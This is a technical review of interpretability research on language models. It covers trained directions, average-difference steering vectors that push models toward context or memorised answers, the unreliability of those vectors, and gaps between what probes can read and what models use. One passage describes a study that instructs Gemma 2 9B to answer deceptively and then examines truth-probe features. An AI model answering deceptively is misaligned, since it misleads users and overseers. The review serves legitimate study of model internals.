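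They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using shopping sentences like those of McDougall and colleagues. For example, when a sentence mentions John and Mary and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "Mary". They trained one direction inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

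| What the patch replaces | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Makelov and colleagues found that one trained direction inside the MLP had a large effect, even though replacing the whole activation slightly helped the correct name. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores. They found an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

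The residual-stream direction passed the test and was similar to the direction that most affects the attention of the heads that copy the name (a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical). Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier layers have written at that position passes through it and cannot bypass the patch.

### The reply

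In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include DAS's developers, object to the word "illusion" and regard the findings as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test can reject a faithful direction. For example, in the toy network, they take the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), and remove the part that the output ignores, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

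That calculation holds only if the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the patch by the line the vector lies on, which is equivalent to rescaling the vector to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 reduces to the same line, so it also passes. With only one output number, the test can't separate the two directions. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden activation swaps the two directions' roles.

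The objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that moving nearly half of the logit lead is a lot for one component, since several usually contribute. They had also trained directions that made GPT-2 XL put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but each was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say such a direction shows only that one can find a way to produce a given answer.

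Minder and colleagues' direction avoids most of the criticism from both sides. They trained it in the residual stream on many facts, tested it on others, and found that it changes most answers. They also report that copying the whole residual stream at layer 16 switches which instruction the model follows, so this location, unlike GPT-2's MLP, encodes the model's choice.

Restricting the search to a straight line gives some further protection against spurious fits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that sufficiently flexible non-linear mappings could fit a proposed mechanism almost perfectly even to models that couldn't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

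### Larger effects than the whole activation

Later work shows that results from the residual stream can also mislead. In the GPT-2 experiment, the trained direction there had a larger effect than the whole activation, 141% against 124%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole shifts the logits by 4 and patching one direction shifts them by 6, patching the rest must shift them by about −2. The direction has a larger effect because it excludes components that shift the logits the other way, and this doesn't make it a purer representation of the concept.

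Cross-entropy, the loss that Minder and colleagues used, favors trained directions with larger effects than replacing the whole activation, because the loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more probable. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction just before the output that had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Earlier in the networks they studied, trained directions had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at most locations, including some where copying it had no significant effect. Training directions to match the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess. Pair accuracy can't detect such an excess because it counts a changed answer the same however far the logits move.

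Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested directly whether training finds dormant pathways. In four models, they planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, and trained DAS directions in the residual stream. When the planted pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful edits on a task of choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on those pathways.

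Natural cases seem much rarer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons behaving abnormally. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task did, but only when Liu and Chen prevented training from using the genuine direction. Their method is less reliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

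Neither study tested the context-use direction. Its transfer between versions of Llama doesn't rule out a dormant route, because related models share most of their weights and could share such a route as well. The constants 6 and −6 add to the uncertainty because they put the activation at positions the model rarely or never reaches by itself.

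## Steering with the average difference between prompts

Minder and colleagues had to train their direction on pairs of prompts. There is a simpler way to get a steering vector. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of prompts, A and B, averages the activations at one layer for each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>.

Adding αv to the residual stream moves activations towards those of set A if α is positive and towards those of set B if α is negative. Because v includes every way the two sets differ, its effect depends largely on the choice of prompts.

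In 2026, Farahani and colleagues compared false sentences relevant to the question with irrelevant ones, and concluded that copying is easier to induce than recall. The same year, Lou, Hu and colleagues compared questions with and without a false passage in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, and argued that one direction controls the choice of source across many tasks.

### Relevant and irrelevant sentences

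One of Farahani and colleagues' questions is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on. The memorised answer is Antarctica. The relevant sentence places the ridge in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas only as a source of seeds for gardeners. Both sentences contain the false answer and are 12 to 16 words long, so the average difference should mainly reflect whether the sentence is relevant to the question. The full set has 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact.

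They subtracted the average for relevant sentences from the average for irrelevant ones. A positive α should therefore make the model treat a relevant sentence as irrelevant and return to its memorised answer, and a negative α should do the opposite. They computed separate vectors for the tokens of the false answer, the tokens of the subject's name, and the last token of the prompt.

They tested on questions from two other datasets, keeping those for which a model could produce both answers. To test recall, they put a direct false statement in the prompt, such as a wrong birthplace "according to records". To test copying, they put the false answer in a vague sentence about official logs or archives, which models usually ignore. The table gives exact-match rates on one dataset, PopQA, for edits at the false answer's tokens in the best layer. α is 30 for recall and −3 for copying. Unlike the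 other two models, T5Gemma processes the prompt with one network and generates the answer with another.

| Model | Recall, question first | Recall, sentence first | Copying, question first | Copying, sentence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74% | 70% | 46% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 52% | 15% | 8% |

Without the edit, the direct false statement brought the rate of memorised answers close to zero, so almost all of the recall measured with the edit is a gain. The copying figures are harder to interpret because the paper's captions label them as rates after steering, but its text gives nearly the same numbers as the rates of memorised answers on question-first prompts before steering.

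### Is copying easier to induce?

Farahani and colleagues argue that the two directions are asymmetric because steering toward copying took a tenth of the strength that steering toward recall did. Steering toward copying also worked at all three positions and barely raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is as text. Steering toward recall worked only at the false answer's tokens and raised perplexity sharply.

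Their attention measurements suggest why the edit's position matters. An edit at the false answer's tokens made later layers attend less to that answer and more to the subject, and the memorised answer then overtook the false one. Edits at the subject or the last token also reduced copying but didn't bring back the memorised answer. Similarly, when a stronger attention weight stopped GPT-2 small from saying "Google", it produced a third answer. To copy, a model needs only a word already in the prompt, but to recall the memorised answer it must drop that word and retrieve another.

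The success rates in the table favour the other conclusion, since recall beat copying for every model and both prompt orders. The tenfold difference in α is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer has its own vector. In Gemma, the best layer was 6 for recall and 12 for copying, so the two values of α multiply different vectors. The prompt also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and otherwise to use their own knowledge, so an edit towards recall had to overcome an instruction that favoured copying. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have affected their results.

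Other methods don't show a consistent asymmetry either. Scaling head 15.7 and SpARE worked better when steering towards the context. PH3 gained slightly more when steering towards memory, and the trained control reached high rates in both directions. The asymmetry probably depends on the edit and the prompt, and I don't expect it to hold for language models in general.

### With and without a passage

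Lou and colleagues used a simpler pair of prompts. One contains only a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the other puts a false statement before it, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." To compute the vector, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in five wordings but answered with the false alternative when the statement was added. This ensures that the model knows the fact and that the statement can override it.

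Let μ<sub>Q</sub> be the average activation at the last token for the question alone, and μ<sub>P</sub> the average with the passage. The steering vector is v = μ<sub>Q</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>. Adding αv to the runs with a passage changes their average from μ<sub>P</sub> to

μ<sub>P</sub> + α(μ<sub>Q</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>).

With α = 1, this average equals μ<sub>Q</sub>, so the last token's activation is, on average, what it would be without the passage. A negative α has no such natural target, because it moves the average away from both groups. With α = −1, the average becomes 2μ<sub>P</sub> − μ<sub>Q</sub>, as if the passage had twice its average effect on the activation.

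To choose the layer, they computed the cosine similarity of the two averages,

μ<sub>Q</sub> · μ<sub>P</sub> / (|μ<sub>Q</sub>| |μ<sub>P</sub>|),

and took the layer where it was lowest, leaving out the final layer because its activations mostly encode the finished answer. This gave layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B. The rule needs no trial edits. When they did try every layer, the best results came at or near the chosen ones.

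Where in a layer the edit is made can matter a great deal. In Gemma, editing the residual stream after the layer's MLP gave 80.9% memorised answers on NQ-Swap. Editing it between the attention heads and the MLP gave 33.8%, about the same as no edit. In Qwen, the earlier point worked better, with 62.4% against 54.6%.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that average-difference vectors had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B for five kinds of question, including geography. Those vectors pointed towards one answer, such as "Paris", and worked only in late layers, where the logit lens could already read such answers. Across 24 kinds of question, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models). Lou and colleagues' vector averages over many questions, so it favours a source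 instead of a word. It can work in earlier layers because later layers can still retrieve the answer.

On NQ-Swap, steering towards memory raised memorised answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma. Steering towards the context raised context answers from 49.4% to 55.5% in Llama and from 52.6% to 65.4% in Gemma. Mistral also gained slightly more when steered towards memory, and only Qwen gained more when steered towards the context, which is further evidence against a general advantage for copying. However, the models could answer the test questions without a passage, which makes recall easier. The edit still worked when the evidence for the false answer was stronger. At the strongest of four levels, it raised Llama's memorised answers from 17.1% to 47.9%.

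### Adding an instruction to the contrast

*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) steers only towards the context, to make models follow retrieved documents. Each prompt in the first set contains a false passage, a question and an instruction to answer only from the passage. Each prompt in the second set contains only the question. They subtract the second set's average activations from the first's, so here a positive α favours the context, and they add the resulting vector at every token the model writes.

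With α = 2, Llama 3.1 8B gave the context answer to 70.9% of single-fact questions in the ConFiQA dataset, up from 35.3%, and the memorised answer to 9.3%, down from 32.3%. Changing only the prompt worked almost as well, with the unedited model giving the context answer 70.4% of the time when the prompt attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Adding the vector as well raised this to 77.5%.

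On NQ-Swap, the unedited model answered from the context 55.5% of the time. Adding a vector for the passage alone raised this to 67.0%, a vector for the instruction alone raised it to 64.0%, and the combined vector raised it to 75.4%.

Steering was useful only within a narrow range of strengths (α). On 1,000 ConFiQA questions, the share of answers taken from the context peaked at 71% with α = 2, then fell to 57% with α = 3 and 24% with α = 4, where over half of the outputs were visibly repetitive. The share of memorised answers kept falling as α increased.

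### A comparison with earlier methods

Lou and colleagues compared their vector with several earlier edits. The table averages their results over the four models. "Trained control" is Minder and colleagues' one-dimensional direction.

| Method | NQ-Swap, memorised | NQ-Swap, context | MacNoise, memorised | MacNoise, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 39% | 46% | 48% | 25% |
| ContextFocus | 47% | 52% | 52% | 28% |
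| PH3 | 52% | 52% | 52% | 29% |
| Trained control | 54% | 53% | 56% | 30% |
| SpARE | 60% | 58% | 60% | 34% |
| JuICE | 61% | 57% | 61% | 34% |
| Average difference | 63% | 59% | 63% | 35% |

The average difference ranks first in every column, but it leads the better of SpARE and JuICE by at most about two points. In Llama on NQ-Swap, SpARE produced more memorised answers (58.7% against 56.8%) and ContextFocus produced more context answers (56.8% against 55.5%). A vector from simple subtraction therefore seems to perform about as well as methods that need an autoencoder or a second run.

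Lou and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, and researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully. Their paper also credits PH3 and JuICE to each other's authors. They found that ContextFocus raised Llama's rate of context answers on NQ-Swap by 7 points, whereas Anand and colleagues independently reported 20. Part of the gap may come from the choice of questions, and part from scoring, because Lou and colleagues don't count an output that contains both answers.

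### Agreeing and irrelevant passages

A vector that separates prompts with a passage from prompts without one might have little to do with conflict. To test this, Lou and colleagues computed two more vectors in the same way. For one, they replaced the false passage with a passage that supports the memorised answer, and for the other, they used an unrelated passage. The table shows the results averaged over four datasets.

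| Passage behind the vector | Memorised answers, steering to memory | Context answers, steering to context |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 41% | 50% |
| Conflicting | 75% | 66% |
| Agreeing | 64% | 56% |
| Irrelevant | 65% | 55% |

The conflicting passage gave the best vector for steering both towards memory and towards the context, which supports the paper's conclusion that the direction represents more than sensitivity to context. But the two vectors unrelated to conflict still produced about 70% of the gain towards memory, and all three vectors point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. Most of the effect towards memory therefore seems to come from making the model act as if there were no passage, as the calculation with α = 1 would suggest. Conflict matters more when steering towards the context, where the other two vectors produced only about a third of the gain.

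### Transfer to other datasets

The next test applied the vector and strengths from NQ-Swap to four other datasets. The table shows memorised answers before and after the edit.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% → 83.9% | 27.6% → 92.8% | 2.4% → 27.4% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% → 60.0% | 45.5% → 77.6% | 50.4% → 56.4% |
| MemoTrap | 66.7% → 75.4% | 76.1% → 78.8% | 83.8% → 85.8% |
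| CounterFact | 35.7% → 38.9% | 48.0% → 76.8% | 26.3% → 39.8% |

The rate of memorised answers rose in all twelve cases, and steering in the opposite direction raised the rate of context answers in every case. Memorised answers had the most room to rise on ParaConflict, because its long false passages had pushed their rate so low. The gain on CounterFact was slight only for Llama, whose rate of context answers also barely rose there (from 60.0% to 60.7%).

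The size of Llama's gains is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives two different steered rates for it on CounterFact, 48.1% and 54.4%. The table that reports 48.1% also shows that the number of valid outputs fell from 2,160 without the edit to 1,565 with it. If the percentages are shares of valid outputs, the number of memorised answers fell from about 780 to about 753. On ParaConflict, the same calculation gives a rise from about 272 to about 1,444, so the gain there remains after accounting for the number of valid outputs.

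### Retrieval, conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues then used the NQ-Swap vector on tasks where the model has to use information from the prompt but may have no conflicting answer in memory. The largest gains were on RGB, a set of 100 questions with deliberately false retrieved passages. RGB counts the false answer as correct. For example, one answer scored as correct named Dominic Thiem instead of Andy Murray as the 2013 Wimbledon champion. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%, and the other three models gained 5 to 17 points.

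Most other gains were small. On CRAG, which uses ordinary web passages, Llama rose from 23.7% to 25.8%. It gained 2 to 5 points on three tests of memory for long conversations, and 1.4 and 0.4 points on two tests of following rules about format and content. Qwen's rise from 28.2% to 45.4% on one of the conversation tests was an exception. These tasks also require the model to find the right passage and reason about it, and a stronger preference for the prompt can't provide those abilities.

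The paper's examples of corrected answers on these tasks all use a positive α, which in the rest of the paper steers the model towards memory. Either the sign convention changed for these tasks or the improvement comes from something other than a preference for context.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these results are rates over whole datasets. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to look closely at single inputs. They tested average-difference vectors in Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each question, they tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line relating strength to the wanted option's lead in logits. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it pushes the model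 the other way.

Slopes varied widely in every dataset, and in several almost half were negative. Some of the variation came from the answer format. A vector might work better when the wanted option was "A" than when it was "B", or better for "Yes" than for "No", even though the prompts used to compute it were balanced.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same in 36 of these datasets. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They traced much of this to the pairs of prompts used to compute the vector. Each pair i has a difference d<sub>i</sub>, and v is the average of these differences. Steering was stronger and fewer inputs moved the wrong way when the d<sub>i</sub> pointed in similar directions. The average described few of the pairs well when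 their directions varied widely. Braun (2026), in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour.

These proportions come from questions about personality and may not hold for conflicts between facts. Lou and colleagues' pairs always differ by the presence of a passage, so the differences may be unusually consistent from pair to pair. Still, they list facts for which the edit failed. In one case, the prompt said that George V Coast is in Africa, and the model kept answering "Africa" at every positive strength up to 3 instead of giving the memorised answer, Antarctica.

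Raising the strength is a poor remedy for inputs that don't respond to steering. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts did not respond at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved the logits of nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. Anand and colleagues likewise say that a strength above their fixed α = 2 would help some inputs but damage others. Researchers are now trying to predict which inputs will respond. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict success before the model writes its full answer, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tests whether well-separated activations predict it.

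### How an average hides reversals

Suppose an edit meant to raise the memorised answer's lead raises it by 3 logits on 70 questions and lowers it by 1 on another 30. The average rise of 1.8 logits looks like a clear success, even though the edit moved the lead in the wrong direction on 30% of the questions.

Rates of answers hide reversals in the same way. If p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are the rates of memorised answers before and after an edit, then

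p<sub>1</sub> = p<sub>0</sub> + gained − lost.

Llama's 23.1-point rise on NQ-Swap, from 33.7% to 56.8%, is only the difference between the share of questions gained and the share lost. The edit could have gained 23.1% of the questions and lost none, or gained 33.1% and lost 10%. The possible loss is smaller for Gemma, at most 19.1%, because only that share of its outputs failed to count as memorised answers after the edit.

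Averages can also make the change look more gradual than it is. Lou and colleagues plot smooth curves as α varies, but the curves would also be smooth if each question's answer switched abruptly at a different value of α. They note that the curves don't show how individual answers change. Some of their examples do pass through a stage with both answers. After a prompt that credited "White Wedding" to Dido, increasing α added Billy Idol to a model's output but never removed Dido. In samples of 100 outputs that they used to check their scoring, about a third of those from ParaConflict and MemoTrap contained both answers.

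## Whether the unedited model uses the steering direction

A vector can make a model answer "Warsaw" instead of "London" without being something the model normally relies on to choose between them. If an experimenter adds a small edit αv to one prompt's activation, Warsaw's lead in logits changes by roughly

α(g · v),

where g is the gradient, a vector listing how strongly the lead responds to each number in the activation. Adding any vector w that is perpendicular to g leaves this change the same. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so there are 4,095 independent directions for w. The change of answer can't show which of all these vectors, if any, the unedited model uses.

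*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a similar result for all the logits together, provided that some directions affect none of them. Its experiments on traits such as politeness are less convincing. In Llama, vectors from two methods had similar effects on sentiment although they pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). This could also mean that neither vector had much effect. The gradient differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector that works on thousands of prompts has fewer equivalents than the formula suggests.

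The dispute over trained directions was also about whether a direction that can control a model's output is one the model normally uses. For conflicts between the context and the model's memory, the most direct evidence comes from swapping values that the model produces by itself.

### Changing only the authority of a claim

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a false claim fixed and varied how authoritatively the prompt presented it. A high-authority prompt reads "The grass is definitely purple", while in a low-authority one the claim is worded as "an unverified rumor". Both prompts then ask what colour the grass is, and the model chooses among twelve colours. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim on 90% of high-authority prompts and 14% of low-authority ones.

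To find a direction for authority, they used prompts whose claim was true, so context and memory agreed. At each layer, they took the average difference d between the last token's activations on 200 high-authority and 200 low-authority prompts, then rescaled d to length 1 to get a direction s. The correct answer is "green" whether the prompt presents green as a certainty or a rumour, so d shouldn't just encode a choice between two colours.

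Adding 4d at one layer raised the rate of context answers on low-authority prompts from 14% to 76%, and subtracting 3d lowered it on high-authority prompts from 90% to 6%. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. On 76% of prompts, the colour whose logit rose most was the one stated in the prompt, so the vector doesn't just favour a particular colour. But these edits are three or four times the average natural difference between the two groups, so they have the same weakness as the settings of 6 and −6 that Minder and colleagues used.

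### Swapping the natural values

Shih and colleagues then paired high- and low-authority prompts that make the same false claim and swapped the activation's coordinate along s between them. In Qwen and Llama, they swapped it at the eight even-numbered layers from 10 to 24, each time inserting the value from the partner prompt's unedited run and letting the layers in between recompute. Each inserted value therefore occurs naturally, but its combination with the rest of the other prompt's activation may not.

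Let p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>L</sub> be the rates of context answers before the swap, p<sub>L←H</sub> the rate on low-authority prompts that received high-authority values, and p<sub>H←L</sub> the rate after the opposite swap. The measure of success is

gap closure = [(p<sub>L←H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>) + (p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>H←L</sub>)] / (p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>).

Suppose the swaps raise the low rate from 14% to 40% and lower the high rate from 90% to 64%. The gap then shrinks from 76 points to 24, so the closure is 52/76, or 68%.

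At 100% closure, the two groups would give context answers equally often. If the coordinate carried the whole effect of authority, swapping it would make the groups trade places, and the closure would be 200%. A closure of 68% therefore means that each swap reproduces, on average, about a third of the effect of changing the wording. The paper's abstract describes this result as reproducing 68% of the shift, which overstates how much of the effect the coordinate carries.

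The swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while swaps along random directions closed almost none. This is better evidence than successful steering that the unedited model uses information along these directions. At least in these tests, some of authority's effect works through something other than these directions, and in OLMo most of it does.

Random directions are a weak control because activations vary little along most of them. Shih and colleagues also tried directions built from real differences between activations, after removing the authority component. In Qwen, the authority swap had about seven times the effect of the strongest such control, or more by some of the paper's figures. The ratio was 2.9 in Llama and 2.2 in OLMo. A second control used random directions weighted towards those along which activations vary most. Against this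 control, the ratio was only 1.2 in Llama, and the authority swap had only a marginal advantage in OLMo. The evidence that authority itself matters, rather than any prominent variation, is therefore strong in Qwen and fairly weak in the other two models.

### More coordinates, less specificity

A single coordinate may not be enough to capture authority. Shih and colleagues added up to three more at each layer, derived from prompts that did contain a conflict, and tested them in Qwen on 24 subjects they had not used before. The average effect of a swap, where 100% is a complete exchange, was 33% with one coordinate, 69% with two and 84% with four.

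But coordinates built from shuffled authority labels also worked. With two coordinates, the shuffled version did at least as well as the one built from the real labels in all 99 attempts, and with four it did so in 66 of 99. The extra coordinates influence the answer without being specific to authority, so a set of directions that includes them can control the answer better but explain it less well. One possible reason is that the conflict prompts lead the model towards different colours, so the extra coordinates may carry over part of the answer itself.

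### Transferring a direction or a value

A swap needs a direction, which determines which part of the activation to change, and a value to insert there. Shih and colleagues tested whether each transfers to a second task, in which the model says what material an object is made of. The table shows how much of the authority gap each combination closed on the material questions in Qwen.

| Direction learned on | Values taken from | Gap closed |
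|---|---|---|
| Materials | Materials | 57% |
| Colours | Materials | 9% |
| Materials | Colours | 68% |

The colour direction hardly worked on materials, where the best control closed 4% of the gap. In the opposite test, the material direction closed 21% of the gap on colours, compared with 74% for the colour direction in the same experiment. So the two tasks mostly depend on different directions.

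When the direction came from the material task, values from the colour task worked at least as well as the material task's own. Without rescaling, they closed 76% of the gap between high- and low-authority prompts in the average probability of the context answer. Shih and colleagues also rescaled them to match the material task's range, but this didn't help. The rescaled values lowered the average probability from 60.0% to 34.9% on high-authority prompts and raised it from 2.9% to 17.3% on low-authority ones. When they broke the link between the values and their authority labels, the values closed only 8% of the gap.

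Replacing the individual values with the average high or low value worked about as well (70%), so the transfer seems to carry little more than a high or low setting at each layer, not detailed information about a particular claim. The comparison is also somewhat loose because the researchers estimated the two tasks' directions with different prompts and chose which detailed comparisons to report after they knew the main result.

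Lou and colleagues' steering vector transferred much more widely, perhaps because the presence of a passage is a more general difference than authority. They also chose the vector's strength based on its effect on the answers, whereas a swap can move an activation only as far as two natural prompts differ. The fact that one vector works on many datasets doesn't by itself show that the model uses the same direction on all of them.

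### Readable information the model may not use

In a third test, Shih and colleagues learned an authority direction from facts about states and applied it to facts about countries, then did the reverse. A randomly chosen high-authority prompt scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen low-authority one in at least 99.5% of pairs. Yet swapping the value along the direction at any one of Qwen's 28 layers changed the rate of context answers by at most 1.4 points on countries and 3.8 on states, compared with authority gaps of 45 and 49 points.

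This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used a direction from another task and edited one layer at a time. On colours, single-layer swaps had less effect than eight-layer swaps. Adding redundant sentences, such as statements that each entity is itself, reduced the unedited model's authority gap to 12 points on countries and 6.5 on states, but the direction still predicted the authority level almost perfectly. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. A claim's authority can therefore remain readable from a model's activations even when the model relies on it much less.

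Before work on steering, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses the information that can be read from it. The study trained probes to read grammatical properties from BERT, an early language model, and then removed all the information the probes could use. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information left the accuracy of BERT's word predictions unchanged at 94%. Removing detailed information about parts of speech cut the accuracy to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Probes could read both properties, but only the parts of speech mattered for BERT's word predictions at the point in the network where the information was removed.

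Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split within a single probe that detects truth in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, and compared the 100 features most aligned with the probe to the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Only 12 were on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for the same number of features found only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

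In one test, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of which answer was correct, so even these features did not control whether the model answered honestly.

Directions that can be used to read a property from a model's activations sometimes also control that property. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reliably changed the language in which several models wrote by adding a direction that distinguishes languages. Removing the direction didn't completely erase the language, so the direction was only part of how the models represented it.

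### A near-perfect readout with few corrections

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make a model act on information that a probe can read from its activations. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 messages and case descriptions about patients, 144 of which described a hazard that required action. The model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A probe on its activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time.

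Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but they subtract a detection rate from a ranking score. The detection rate also depends on how they classified the answers, and a less strict set of keywords raised it to 73%. It is also unclear how much medical knowledge the probe needed. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that only recognised the source would score about 83%. A probe on the first layer scored 96%, which suggests that the wording alone revealed much about which cases were hazardous.

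They then tried several edits, some on Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of labelled medical concepts. The table counts the missed hazards that each edit corrected and the previously caught hazards that the model missed after the edit. The two average-difference vectors point from missed hazards towards detected ones.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
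|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Average difference at layer 22, α = 5, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Average difference at layer 23, α = 10, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Editing the hazard concepts worked no better than editing random ones. The two average-difference vectors helped, but their effect was limited. At α = 5, the one at layer 23 corrected 10 more cases than it spoiled, while a random vector spoiled 6 more than it corrected. At α = 1, neither average-difference vector helped. The best result came from the highest strength the researchers tried, so a stronger edit might have corrected more than a quarter of the errors.

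Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the autoencoder edit. But neither the hazard features nor random features changed a single case, so the edit may have been too weak. The study is good evidence that a nearly perfect probe doesn't provide a working way to control the model, but poor evidence that the model never uses the information, since an edit can also fail because it targets the wrong layer or direction.

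Other work reports the same pattern. *COMPASS* (2026) finds that steering the attention heads whose activations best indicate whether an answer is correct brings little or no improvement. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering along a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations over twelve tokens of the model's reasoning produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases, so the activations evidently held some of the information that determines the action outside the chosen direction.

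### Vectors much larger than natural changes

Even when a vector works, it may not recreate a state that the model normally reaches. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In one task, translation into Spanish, a correct prompt pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", while a shuffled prompt pairs the same words incorrectly. Adding the function vector to a shuffled prompt should restore correct translations.

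They compared the vector with the model's own activations on the correct prompt. As a reference edit, they copied those activations into the shuffled run at the last token, at the chosen layer and every later one. This full restoration gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. The table shows how much each edit raised the right answer's lead over an alternative, as a percentage of the rise from full restoration.

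| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector, shrunk to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural change, enlarged to the vector's size | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Another task's vector, same size | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random vector, same size | 17.5% | −31.6% |

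The function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled to the natural size, it had almost no effect. Copying the correct activation at one layer also failed, so the vector can't have worked by putting the last token into its normal state at that layer.

That conclusion is narrow. Full restoration was almost certain to succeed because it also replaces the activation after the last layer. The one-layer copy is a much harder test, since later layers can still attend to the shuffled examples. Shih, Winnicki and Darve note that the normal state for the task could be at other tokens or spread over several layers. They also studied only one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there.

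In Llama, the task's own vector had a clear positive effect and control vectors of the same size did not, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, a same-size vector for an unrelated task worked slightly better than the task's own vector. The task's own vector still beat a random one by a wide margin, so a comparison with only the random vector would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task.

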